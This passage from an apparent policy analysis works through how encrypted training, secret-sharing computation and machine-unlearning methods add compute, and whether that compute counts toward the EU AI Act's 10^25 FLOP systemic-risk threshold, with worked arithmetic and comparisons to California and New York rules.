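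Encryption adds a small random error to each integer and then hides it behind a mask that only the holder of the secret key can remove. Suppose the errors are +2 and −1, which gives 1,502 and 2,249. In a toy version with the secret key s = 3, the owner picks a random number a for each value and sends the server the pair (a, b), where b = a × s + value:

- for 1.5: a₁ = 412 and b₁ = 412 × 3 + 1,502 = 2,738
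- for 2.25: a₂ = 95 and b₂ = 95 × 3 + 2,249 = 2,534

The owner can recover each value as b − a × s. The server does not know s, but it can still multiply the two values, because:

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s²

The server calculates the three coefficients, 6,938,092, 1,304,118 and 39,140. When the owner substitutes s = 3, the result is 3,377,998. Both inputs were scaled by 1,000, so the product is scaled by a million and represents about 3.378. The exact answer is 3.375. The difference is noise, which grows as the server performs more operations.

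So far the server has done four multiplications instead of one, and two more steps follow. The first is key switching, in which the server uses extra key material from the owner to turn the three-part result back into a pair. The second is rescaling, in which it divides by 1,000 and rounds, so that the scaling factor returns to 1,000. *nGraph-HE2* (2019), which presents a system for running neural networks on encrypted data, describes rescaling as the encrypted counterpart of rounding off inaccurate final digits.

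The real scheme calculates modulo a very large number, so results wrap around like the hours on a clock. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) explains that every rescaling makes this modulus smaller and uses up one "level". Once the levels run out, the server cannot multiply again until it refreshes the encrypted number by bootstrapping. It first reinterprets the number under a larger modulus, which adds an unknown multiple of the old modulus to the hidden value. It then removes that multiple with a polynomial approximation, without decrypting anything in either step. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, report that one bootstrapping is more than 100 times as computationally demanding as an encrypted multiplication.

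In practice, a and b are polynomials with thousands of integer coefficients. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials that have 65,536 coefficients and hold up to 32,768 real numbers, so one encrypted multiplication can replace 32,768 ordinary ones. Without this packing, the overhead would be far larger.

CKKS can add and multiply but cannot directly divide or compute exponentials. Rho and colleagues approximated e^x by (1 + x/2^k)^(2^k), which takes k squarings. They also replaced softmax, the function that language models normally use to weigh the relevance of tokens, with a simpler function that took 1.44 seconds under encryption instead of 8.99. Changes like this can affect the finished model's quality.

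### One multiplication on secret shares

Secure multi-party computation also uses integers. Suppose a hospital wants two servers to multiply x = 6 by y = 7 without learning either number. The servers calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of every result. The hospital splits 6 into 81 and 25, which add up to 106, or 6 modulo 100, and gives one share to each server. It splits 7 the same way, into 40 and 67. A single share reveals nothing about the original number, because the other share could bring the total to any number from 0 to 99.

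To add secret-shared numbers, each server only has to add its own shares. To multiply them, the servers need a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. A helper or a preparatory protocol distributes shares of all three to the servers beforehand.

| Number | True value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 81 | 25 |
| y | 7 | 40 | 67 |
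| a | 2 | 59 | 43 |
| b | 5 | 71 | 34 |
| c = a × b | 10 | 92 | 18 |

The servers subtract their shares and exchange the results to reveal d = x − a = 4 and e = y − b = 2. This is safe because neither server knows a or b. The product they want is:

x × y = (a + d)(b + e) = c + d × b + e × a + d × e

Each server can calculate its part from its own shares, and only server A adds the last term:

- server A: 92 + 4 × 71 + 2 × 59 + 4 × 2 = 502, which becomes 2
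- server B: 18 + 4 × 34 + 2 × 43 = 240, which becomes 40

The new shares, 2 and 40, add up to 42. The servers performed five multiplications instead of one, in addition to the work of making the triple, and had to exchange messages. Functions such as softmax take many more messages because the servers must break them down into additions, multiplications and comparisons.

### Measured overheads

Rho and colleagues fine-tuned a small, two-layer, BERT-style language model on encrypted text. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. On eight Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards, one pass through a dataset of film-review sentences took 130 hours, and one through a larger question-answering dataset took 202 hours.

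Zhang and colleagues made the same kind of fine-tuning about eight times faster by changing how numbers are packed and matrices are multiplied. On one Nvidia H200 chip, a batch of 16 texts with 128 tokens each took 650.6 seconds, compared with 5,238 seconds for their reimplementation of the earlier method. Their method needed 919 bootstrappings per batch, which took 407 seconds.

The running time gives a rough upper limit on the overhead. The model's two layers have about 12 million parameters, so the usual formula gives about 1.5 × 10^11 FLOP for an unprotected batch. The European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for the H100, a chip with similar speed. At that rate, a chip could perform 6.4 × 10^17 operations in 650.6 seconds, about four million times the unprotected figure. This is an upper limit because such chips perform the integer arithmetic used in encryption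 far more slowly than their peak speed.

*CryptGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021) used secure multi-party computation to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on three servers with one V100 chip each. An update on 128 images took 11.30 seconds, about 1,100 times as long as the 0.0099 seconds it took without protection. The servers exchanged almost 7 gigabytes per update.

Language models require more communication. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer language model, on three servers with A100 chips. One update with texts of 512 tokens took about 650 seconds and 971 gigabytes of traffic, and a complete run on shorter film-review sentences took 65.9 hours and 67 terabytes. Overheads also depend on programming details. In *PriFFT* (2025), a simpler way of shortening numbers after multiplication cut the time for one pass through a film-review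 dataset with BERT from 85 minutes to 40.

The protected models were nearly as good as unprotected ones with the same design. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and reached 90.35% accuracy, against 90.41% without encryption. In Rho and colleagues' experiments, the average score over six language tasks was 0.662 with encryption and 0.677 without it. The original design with softmax and full fine-tuning scored 0.707, so the simplifications that made encryption practical apparently reduced quality more than the encryption itself did. Most of the extra compute is separable overhead, but adapting a model to encryption can also make it somewhat less efficient.

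### Extra operations and waiting time

A slowdown is a ratio of times, and only part of it matters under a law that counts operations. Mihara ran the same 100 encrypted updates on a CPU and on a GPU. The GPU was 49 times faster, taking 293 seconds instead of 14,268, but the underlying calculation and the resulting parameters were the same.

With multi-party computation, the chips also spend time waiting for messages. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compares methods for running finished models rather than training them, but network delay slows training in the same way. It estimates that BERT-Base, a 12-layer model, takes 5.3 seconds to process one input over a fast local network with a round-trip delay of 0.02 milliseconds, and 183 seconds with the same bandwidth but a delay of 70 milliseconds. The servers perform the same arithmetic in both cases. Homomorphic encryption takes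 an estimated 149 seconds over either network, because the server does nearly all the work alone.

*Federated Inference* (2026) removes the network by running CrypTen, a library for multi-party computation, with a single party. Producing an answer still took about 50 to 200 times as long as without protection. This slowdown comes from calculation rather than messages, but it measures time rather than the number of operations, and the ratio could differ for training.

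As with differential privacy, a provider that multiplies chip-hours by its usual utilisation would overstate the total. In Huang and colleagues' example, the provider's estimate would rise 35-fold only because the servers were farther apart.

### How close these runs come to a threshold

The 202-hour run by Rho and colleagues used eight cards, for a total of 5.8 million card-seconds. At 10^15 operations per second per card, a high estimate for those cards, the run would have performed 5.8 × 10^21 operations, about 1/1,700 of the EU threshold. The 65.9-hour run in *SecP-Tuning* comes to at most 2.2 × 10^20 operations, calculated at the A100's peak speed.

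*Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning a much larger model, the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, with only part of the training encrypted. The server multiplies encrypted data by the model's public weights. The data owner decrypts each result, carries out the remaining steps, including the parameter updates, and encrypts the numbers again for the next layer. This avoids bootstrapping. Frery and colleagues considered fully encrypted training too computationally demanding for large language models. The fully encrypted model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned in November 2026 still had only two layers.

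The extra computation alone makes it unlikely that anyone will soon train a frontier model this way. With a 10,000-fold overhead, the reference run would take 9 × 10^28 machine operations. The 4,000 chips that could complete the unprotected run in 65 days would need almost 1,800 years. A much smaller model is a more realistic test of the rules.

### Three readings of the EU definition

Suppose a developer trains a model with one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Without protection, this takes:

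6 × 10^9 × (200 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

If protection multiplies the work by 10,000 (an illustrative figure), the machines perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The resulting model is roughly as capable as it would be without protection, and far less capable than the models the threshold is meant to cover. How many of the operations legally count depends on how one reads "floating-point operation".

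| Reading | What counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Machine operations on floating-point numbers | Close to zero if the chips use integer arithmetic |
| Functional | The real-number operations that the protected steps stand for | About 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Total | All machine operations | 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold |

On the literal reading, almost nothing would count under homomorphic encryption, because the server's arithmetic is on integers. The total would be lower than for unprotected training, because the encrypted steps replace the ordinary forward and backward passes. In Frery and colleagues' system, the server's multiplications by the model's weights would not count, so the total would mainly be the data owner's smaller share of the work. A regulator would have good reason to resist this result, because a developer could also avoid counting unprotected training by running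 it on integers.

The literal total can also change with the software. When Tan and colleagues built CryptGPU, the fast matrix routines for graphics chips accepted only floating-point numbers. They therefore split each 64-bit integer into four 16-bit pieces and multiplied the pieces as floating-point numbers, which can represent integers of this size exactly. Of the 16 possible pairs of pieces, 10 affect the result. Each of the three servers computes three such products, so one ordinary matrix multiplication becomes:

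3 servers × 3 products × 10 pairs = 90 floating-point matrix multiplications

For the one-billion-parameter model, that amounts to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the matrix multiplications alone. Rewriting the software to use integer routines would cut this count to nearly zero without changing the model. The same issue could affect newer systems, because CrypTen adopted the technique and *SecP-Tuning* uses CrypTen.

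On the functional reading, an encrypted multiplication of 1.5 by 2.25 counts as one operation on real numbers, however many integer steps it takes. The Act gives this reading some support because it describes floating-point numbers as real numbers that computers typically store as an integer scaled by an exponent. CKKS also represents real numbers by scaled integers, although it uses a common scaling factor instead of storing an exponent with each number. The argument is weakened, however, because after encryption the server handles masked integers, which no longer represent those real numbers directly.

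On this reading, bootstrapping would normally not count, because it returns the same hidden number in a fresh form. It is similar to recomputing activations, which the Commission excludes. However, Zhang and colleagues use a version of bootstrapping that also applies one of the network's functions, so part of the operation does belong to the model. That part would be tiny compared with the matrix multiplications.

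The total reading relies on the Act's broad phrase "cumulative amount of computation", but the same provision measures that computation in floating-point operations. The reading fits California and New York better, because their laws also count integer operations. Even under those laws, 1.2 × 10^25 operations would be well below the 10^26 threshold.

For EU purposes, the functional reading seems the most reasonable of the three. It avoids a near-zero total for a plainly trained model without treating integer operations as floating-point ones. A provider whose software uses floating-point routines for secret shares has a weaker case, because the extra operations fall within the literal definition. The provider would have to argue that they resemble recomputation.

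Preparing Beaver triples is easier to exclude. The triples are random numbers that do not depend on the model's current state, and making them does not update any parameters. Under Erben and colleagues' two-question test, this work would not count.

### How the two permitted estimates diverge

Applying the architecture-based formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, to the one-billion-parameter model gives 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, the functional total. However, the Commission offers this formula only as an approximation for some language models. Its more general version multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. A strict reader could count the operations in an encrypted pass and so arrive at the total reading.

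The hardware-based estimate leaves even more room for choice. Assume that 4,000 H100 chips perform the encrypted integer arithmetic at the same rate as in the reference run, 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second. They would need 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days. Without encryption, they could finish in under 13 minutes. The Commission's formula gives:

4,000 × (7.5 × 10^6) × 10^15 × utilisation = 3 × 10^25 × utilisation

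The formula can give three different estimates for the same run, depending on how utilisation is defined. If utilisation counts operations of any kind as a share of the chips' peak speed, it is 40% and the estimate is 1.2 × 10^25. If the provider calculates it from the number of tokens processed, it is 0.004% and the estimate is 1.2 × 10^21. If only floating-point operations count, both utilisation and the estimate are close to zero.

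The permitted error of 30% is too small to cover this gap. A provider that reports 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP may be wrong by up to 3.6 × 10^20, while the higher estimate is 10,000 times the reported figure. More precise measurement would not help, because the two figures count different things. Taking the geometric mean of both estimates, as Erben and colleagues proposed, would give 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is far below the systemic-risk threshold but 100 times the unprotected figure.

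The provider's documentation should therefore state which operations its utilisation figure covers. Without that record, an outsider could easily misjudge the run from a cloud company's logs, which would show 4,000 chips in use for 87 days, longer than the same chips would need for the 100-billion-parameter reference run.

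## Does machine unlearning count as training?

Under the EU guidelines, unlearning that changes a model's parameters probably counts as training, even though its aim is to remove the influence of certain data. This, too, is an inference from general wording. Quick methods use so little compute that counting it would hardly change the total. Thorough methods can use most of the compute of the original training. For thorough methods, the total depends on how the provider uses the original model. The provider must add the compute from the original training if it reuses the model's weights, but may leave it out if the model serves as a teacher.

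### Two reasons to unlearn

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw their consent and there is no other legal ground for using the data. A model trained on a record may still reproduce parts of it after the record is deleted from the dataset. Article 17 has no special rule for trained models, so how far it requires a provider to change one is unsettled.

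*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two standards for unlearning. Exact unlearning aims for the same parameters that retraining without the data would produce, while approximate unlearning only requires similar outputs.

Other developers want to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to build a cyberweapon, rather than particular records. Deleting a single document may achieve little, because the model could have learned it by combining information from many harmless-looking documents. Developers therefore collect sample texts that represent what the model should lose and what it should keep. These texts need not come from the training data.

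### Retraining, in whole or in part

The most reliable way to unlearn data is to delete it and train the model again from scratch. For the reference run, this takes almost another 9 × 10^24 FLOP, since removing one person's records barely shrinks a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes retraining as often prohibitively expensive for large models.

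Sharded training reduces the computation needed to delete data by preparing for deletion requests in advance. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known version, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for instance by a vote. If someone asks for deletion, the developer has to retrain only the model whose shard contains that person's data. The developer also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves a copy after each slice, so retraining can start from the last copy saved before that person's data was added.

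If the developer of the reference run had trained a 100-billion-parameter model on each of ten shards of 1.5 trillion tokens, each model would have taken 9 × 10^23 FLOP. One deletion would take at most that much again, bringing the total for training and retraining to as much as 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A second deletion in another shard could raise this to 1.08 × 10^25. Handling requests together would avoid only some of the retraining, because ten records in random places would affect six or seven of the ten shards on average.

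It is unclear whether all this compute belongs to one model. The European Commission has a rule for merged or averaged weights, but voting combines only the networks' answers. Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of models that work together this way, so each network would count for only 9 × 10^23 FLOP. But the Commission interprets "model" broadly and might treat ten networks as one model if a provider sells them as one product. The question is unlikely to arise soon for large language models. Lee and colleagues consider exact unlearning impractical at that scale, and each network would learn from only a tenth of the data.

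### Suppression

Gradient-based suppression changes a finished model through a short period of further training. The developer prepares a forget set, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. One method, Gradient Difference, minimises this quantity:

−(error on the forget set) + (error on the retain set)

Each update makes the model worse at predicting the forget set while preserving its performance on the data it should retain. Another method, MaxEnt, trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token on text from the forget set. A third, RMU, pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction on that text.

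These methods need very little compute. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, ten MaxEnt updates cut a small model's accuracy at multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and its accuracy at addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. Judging by the listed batch sizes, the updates used at most about 0.2% as many tokens as the original training. The same share of the reference run's compute would be 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which would raise the total from 9 × 10^24 to 9.02 × 10^24. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with a two-billion-parameter model, the share was about a millionth.

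*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that researchers consider low-compute suppression fragile because it tends to hide knowledge instead of erasing it, so later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can bring the knowledge back. Changing the parameters more does not necessarily help because, as the same paper notes, a random or destructive update can move them a long way without selectively removing any knowledge.

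*DUET* (2026) also uses little compute. It trains a model to imitate only the first token of a teacher's answer. Imitating longer stretches made the model forget only slightly more and noticeably harmed its general abilities.

*Divergence Decoding* (2026) can leave the main model's parameters unchanged. Two auxiliary models adjust its predictions during inference, so its compute total stays the same. The compute for training the auxiliary models would probably fall under the Commission's exclusion for such models. A developer who does not want to run three models at once can train the adjusted behaviour into the main model, using only the forget set. This would take few updates, but they would count towards the main model's total.

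### Suppression followed by distillation

More durable removal takes far more compute. Lee and colleagues first investigated why suppression falls short. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, aiming to remove its Korean ability, and a 300-million-parameter model on arithmetic, aiming to remove multiplication and division. For comparison, they trained "oracle" models on data that excluded the unwanted material.

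They then trained each full model to copy its oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both further on the unwanted material, the full model regained the ability much faster than the oracle learned it. A model that started from random parameters and copied the same outputs learned the ability about as slowly as the oracle. The full model's original parameters had evidently preserved the ability, although its outputs no longer showed it.

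This suggests a two-step method: suppress the ability, then distil the suppressed model into a fresh one. To save compute, Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, in which the student starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

new weight = (1 − α) × suppressed weight + α × β × random number

The value of α determines how much of the old weight is removed, and β scales the random part. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. The student then learns to imitate the suppressed model. In the main experiments, training stopped when the student reached 95% of its teacher's performance on the retained material, or after one pass through the original training data.

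Damaging the model more made the removal more durable, but repairing it then took more training. With α = 0.6, the student needed about 35% of the original training data in the language experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% as much compute.

That last figure is a ratio of training steps, not of FLOP. During distillation the teacher runs a forward pass on every token, which adds two operations per parameter to the student's six. If the batches are the same size, 60–80% of the steps amounts to 80–107% of the FLOP. In the language experiment, the listed settings give smaller batches for distillation than for the original training, which would offset this. The retraining baseline in that experiment was also unusually low because half the original text was Korean, so retraining on the filtered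 data took only half as many tokens as the original training. When the unwanted material is a tiny share of the data, retraining takes almost as much compute as the original run.

The figure also may not hold for large models. Lee and colleagues tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount originally used to train the model. With α = 0.25, the model's score on MMLU fell from 55% to 49%. With α = 0.6, it fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing on a test with four options per question. They attribute the drops to too little training and expect AI companies, which have more compute and the original data, to do better.

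If the reported range holds and only the student's training is counted, UNDO would add 5.4 × 10^24 to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP to the reference run, bringing the total to between 1.44 × 10^25 and 1.62 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold.

### Removing something by training

The three tests of purpose, effect and mechanism give different answers for the two main stages of UNDO.

| Test | Suppression | Distillation into the damaged copy |
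|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does not count: the aim is removal | Debatable: it restores abilities but is not meant to add any |
| Effect | Mostly does not count: the model loses an ability | Counts: the finished model owes much of its ability to this stage |
| Mechanism | Counts: it updates the parameters | Counts: it updates the parameters |

A provider could therefore make a reasonable case for leaving suppression out of the count, but the deduction would be too small to matter. The case for leaving out distillation is weak. Its ultimate purpose may be safety or privacy, but at α = 0.6 the damaged copy of Gemma-2-2B scored no better than chance on MMLU even after some retraining, so a student's capabilities after a longer repair come largely from the repair.

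Erben and colleagues oppose exemptions for safety techniques, arguing that work that makes a model safer often cannot be separated from work that makes it more capable. Full retraining after an erasure request raises the same difficulty, because the provider retrains for privacy reasons but the new model gets all its capabilities from the second run.

### Teacher or source of weights?

If the distillation counts, the original 9 × 10^24 FLOP might count too. The European Commission lets providers exclude the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. But when a provider builds on existing weights, "for example through weight initialisation", it must include the compute that produced them. The table shows what each rule would mean for the reference run. The figures in brackets include the teacher's forward passes.

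| Length of distillation | Original excluded as a parent | Original included as a source of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the original run | 5.4 × 10^24 (7.2 × 10^24) | 1.44 × 10^25 (1.62 × 10^25) |
| 80% | 7.2 × 10^24 (9.6 × 10^24) | 1.62 × 10^25 (1.86 × 10^25) |
| 100% | 9 × 10^24 (1.2 × 10^25) | 1.8 × 10^25 (2.1 × 10^25) |

The teacher's forward passes probably count. The exclusion covers only the parent's training, and the Commission includes forward passes that generate private synthetic data, which a teacher's predictions closely resemble. Erben and colleagues would also count a frozen teacher's forward passes. With these passes included, a student that starts from random weights stays below the threshold only if it trains on fewer than 12.5 trillion tokens, or 83% of the original amount.

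The parent exclusion clearly applies to such a fresh student. The Commission adds that it applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so it should still apply if a regulator regards teacher and student as versions of one model.

UNDO is harder to classify because the original model is both the teacher and the source of the student's weights. Even at α = 0.8, the strongest damage in the main experiments, a fifth of each old weight remains. The better reading is that the original run's compute still counts because the student inherits the original model's weights, and that the exclusion covers the original model only as a teacher. A provider could cite the words about coinciding models to exclude the original run, but that reading would let any developer end a training run with a short period of self-distillation and deduct all the earlier compute.

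The inherited weights also seem to contribute to the result, since less damaged students needed less training to recover. But the Commission sets no minimum for how much of the old weights must remain, so on a literal reading, all the compute from the original run would count even for a student with α = 0.99, which would be a new model for practical purposes.

Calling a method "distillation" does not settle whether the original training run counts. When *Divergence Decoding* trains its behaviour into a single model, the student is the original model with all its weights, so the original run counts.

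California and New York do not exclude the compute used to train a distillation parent, and they add the compute for later "material modifications" to that of the original training run. UNDO seems to be a material modification because it damages and rebuilds the whole model. For a run ten times the size of the reference run, it would raise the total from 9 × 10^25 to between 1.44 × 10^26 and 1.62 × 10^26 operations, above both states' threshold. A developer who distilled into a newly initialized student would have a better argument that the teacher's training was a different run.

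### Discarded runs and later deletions

If a provider retrains a model from scratch, the first run probably doesn't count toward the EU total. The new model contains none of that run's updates, and Erben and colleagues recommend ignoring discarded branches of development. The European Commission also dates a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run, which suggests that a second such run begins a new model. The provider could then report about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, although its chips performed 1.8 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues propose counting all the compute in a project, which would give the higher figure.

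UNDO is meant to save compute, and its student training takes 20–40% less compute than retraining, according to the reported figures. But a provider that uses UNDO reports at least 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the threshold, while one that retrains from scratch stays below it. A provider close to the threshold therefore has a legal reason to choose the method that uses more compute.

Erasure requests often arrive after a model is on the market. If unlearning after release takes the model's total compute above 10^25 FLOP, the provider should notify the Commission. A provider could argue that later unlearning does not count, because the Act's preamble refers to activities "prior to deployment", but the binding article has no such limit, and the Commission treats a provider's later development as part of the same model's lifecycle. The compute used for repeated deletions would add up, because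 the cumulative total does not fall when a model loses data or abilities.

Unlearning is also unlikely to free a provider from the systemic-risk obligations. The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for declassifying a model that has high-impact capabilities. A provider that removes knowledge of biological weapons can present this as part of its risk mitigation, but the obligations still apply. To end them, the provider would have to show that the model's capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models, and removing one dangerous subject would rarely achieve that.

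### When someone else does the unlearning

An outside organisation might remove dangerous knowledge from a freely available model and publish the result. Under the European Commission's criterion, it would become a provider if the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Suppression would fall far below that limit, and UNDO at 60–80% would far exceed it. The α = 0.6 experiments, at 20% and 35%, fall on either side.

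The criterion is a proxy for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission does not distinguish between changes for the better and changes for the worse. An organisation that used enough compute to meet the criterion while making a systemic-risk model safer would have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk obligations itself, but it would have to document only the modification. This fits industry's complaint that compute rules can deter safety modifications.

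If the organisation does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, by the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. The reference-run model belongs to the second group, so its limit would fall from 3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Distillation on about 55 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the tokens used in the original training, would reach that limit. Published figures for parameters and training tokens would normally allow an estimate, so the fixed limit would not apply.

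The rules also leave a gap. If another organisation used 20% of the reference run's compute to unlearn something, the total compute behind the resulting model would be 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. Yet normally nobody would have to notify the Commission, because the original provider stayed below the threshold and the other organisation used too little compute to become a provider.

### Models from before August 2025

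The European Commission does mention unlearning by name in a passage on older models. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. They do not have to retrain these models or make them unlearn anything if:

- this is not possible for actions in the past;
- some information about the training data is unavailable;
- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

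A provider that relies on this must disclose and justify it in its copyright policy and its summary of the training content.

The guidelines concern only the AI Act, so the relief does not extend to Article 17 GDPR, and a provider of an older model may still have to act on an erasure request. If it chooses a thorough unlearning method, the extra compute could take the model over the threshold, because the Commission makes no exception to the counting rules for older models.

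## What is the case for leaving this compute out?

The two main arguments for leaving privacy compute out of the total are that counting it makes the threshold a less accurate guide to capability and that it gives developers a reason to protect data less. The accuracy argument is convincing for operations that only protect data, such as the extra arithmetic in encrypted training, but not for the additional training that makes up for noise. The incentive argument is plausible, but few models come close enough to the threshold for it to matter, and none of those is known to have been trained with these methods at scale.

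### The accuracy argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Legislators count operations because compute approximates capability.
2. Operations that only protect data do not make a model more capable.
3. A total that includes them therefore overstates the model's capability.
4. As a result, a model can cross the threshold while an equally capable model, trained without protection, stays below it.

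The wording of the AI Act supports step 1, since Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities based on the number of operations. One could object that a proxy only has to be roughly right, since the European Commission accepts estimates up to 30% off and Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as an initial filter. But ordinary estimation errors can go in either direction, whereas privacy operations always raise the total, and encryption can raise it by far more than 30%. If all machine operations counted, the one-billion-parameter model in the earlier example of encrypted training would reach 1.2 × 10^25 operations, although 1.2 × 10^21 would produce an equally capable model without encryption.

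Step 2 holds best for encryption and for the masks in federated learning, because the developer ends up with nearly the same parameters as without them. Encryption can still help a model indirectly by giving the developer access to more records, but this isn't a reason to reject the deduction, because the provider would deduct only the operations that encryption adds. The total would still include the six operations per parameter per token that training on the same records would take without encryption.

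The case for leaving compute out is harder to make for differential privacy, because most of the extra compute goes into training on additional tokens, and the model learns from those. A provider that wanted to deduct part of that compute would have to argue that operations should count for less when the model learns less from them.

The principle that compute should be left out when it yields less capability would reach far beyond privacy. A developer who trains on badly written text or chooses a poor batch size also gets less capability per operation, and no threshold law allows a deduction for that. A defender of the deduction could answer that noise, unlike a poor batch size, protects people. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but it concerns what the law should encourage, not how accurately compute measures capability.

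Even where the argument holds, a deduction is only one possible remedy. A provider can already contest the classification, though it bears the burden of proof. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission to the Commission's 2025 consultation, proposes letting providers use capability tests as an alternative to compute thresholds. The document doesn't name its author, but Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economy ministry on 23 June 2025.

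Under this proposal, the provider of a model weakened by noise could present the model's test scores, without anyone having to calculate how many operations were lost to the noise. However, Microsoft acknowledges that benchmarks quickly go out of date and that standard methods are lacking. Tests also need a trained model, whereas a developer can calculate much of the overhead of encryption in advance. For encrypted training, a deduction would therefore give developers more certainty when planning.

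Other respondents also doubted that compute is a good measure, mainly when discussing the lower threshold for general-purpose models. AFME's *Consultation Response* (2025), from an association of banks and other financial firms, suggests also considering a model's architecture and the range of tasks it can perform. FIZ Karlsruhe's *GPAI Consultation*, from a German research institute, argues that training compute is imprecise and hard to determine, and that it should not be used. These objections apply to compute thresholds in general, and neither Microsoft nor AFME mentions privacy methods.

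### The incentive argument

This argument concerns how developers will behave:

1. The systemic-risk obligations are costly.
2. Counting privacy operations can take a model over the threshold.
3. Some developers will therefore protect data less, or not at all.
4. The people whose data they use will be worse off.

Violations can bring large fines, and supervision has begun. In November 2026, Uuk reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Crossing the threshold probably adds less burden for a company that already has a model above it, because that company has the staff and procedures. A smaller company whose first large model ends up just above 10^25 FLOP has more reason to avoid crossing.

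However, the privacy methods that add the most operations are also expensive to run. The reference run, which uses 4,000 chips for 65 days, would cost about $12.5 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Ghost clipping would add about $8 million if it lengthened the run in proportion to its extra operations. Some developers would reject the method because of that cost, even if the law didn't count the extra operations.

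### How many models are close enough?

Counting privacy operations changes a model's classification only if the model would otherwise finish a little below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Most of the largest models are well above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, two of them above 10^26. It forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

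The same forecast allows a rough estimate of how many models finish just below. Kumar and Manning found that models in one tenfold range of training compute together receive 8 to 12.6 times as much compute as those in the range below. Since each of these models also uses about ten times as much compute, the two ranges contain similar numbers of models. For the range just below the largest training run, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year. Suppose that there are also about 15 a year in the range around 10^25, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The number that an 11% overhead would take across the threshold is then:

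15 × log₁₀(1.11) ≈ 0.7 models a year

The table applies this calculation to overheads from earlier examples, assuming that every developer uses the method in question and that all the extra compute counts.

| Extra compute | Example | Models a year that would cross |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Brief suppression to unlearn something | 0.01 |
| 11% | Just enough to take the reference run over | 0.7 |
| 24% | Making up for the loss with eight federated participants | 1.4 |
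| 67% | Ghost clipping | 3.3 |
| 60–80% | Suppression followed by distillation | 3 to 4 |

This estimate is probably too low, and it is not Kumar and Manning's own. Their data covers only notable models, so it misses many that are well below the frontier. Developers who want to avoid the obligations may also aim to stay just below the threshold, which would put more models there than an even spread suggests. Even so, the number is probably small compared with the number of models above the threshold.

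Encrypted training is the exception. If encryption multiplied operations by 10,000 and all of them counted, the many models that would take more than 10^21 FLOP to train without it could cross a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Developers would then have a strong reason to avoid encryption, although the cost of such a run would probably deter them anyway.

The estimate also assumes that developers near the threshold use these methods, and apparently none does so on a large scale. VaultGemma was trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute set as the EU threshold. According to Kumar and Manning, the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, private training would pass the threshold a little over two years after VaultGemma's release in 2025, but no larger private model seems to have followed it so far. The longest recent encrypted run was far smaller than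 VaultGemma's.

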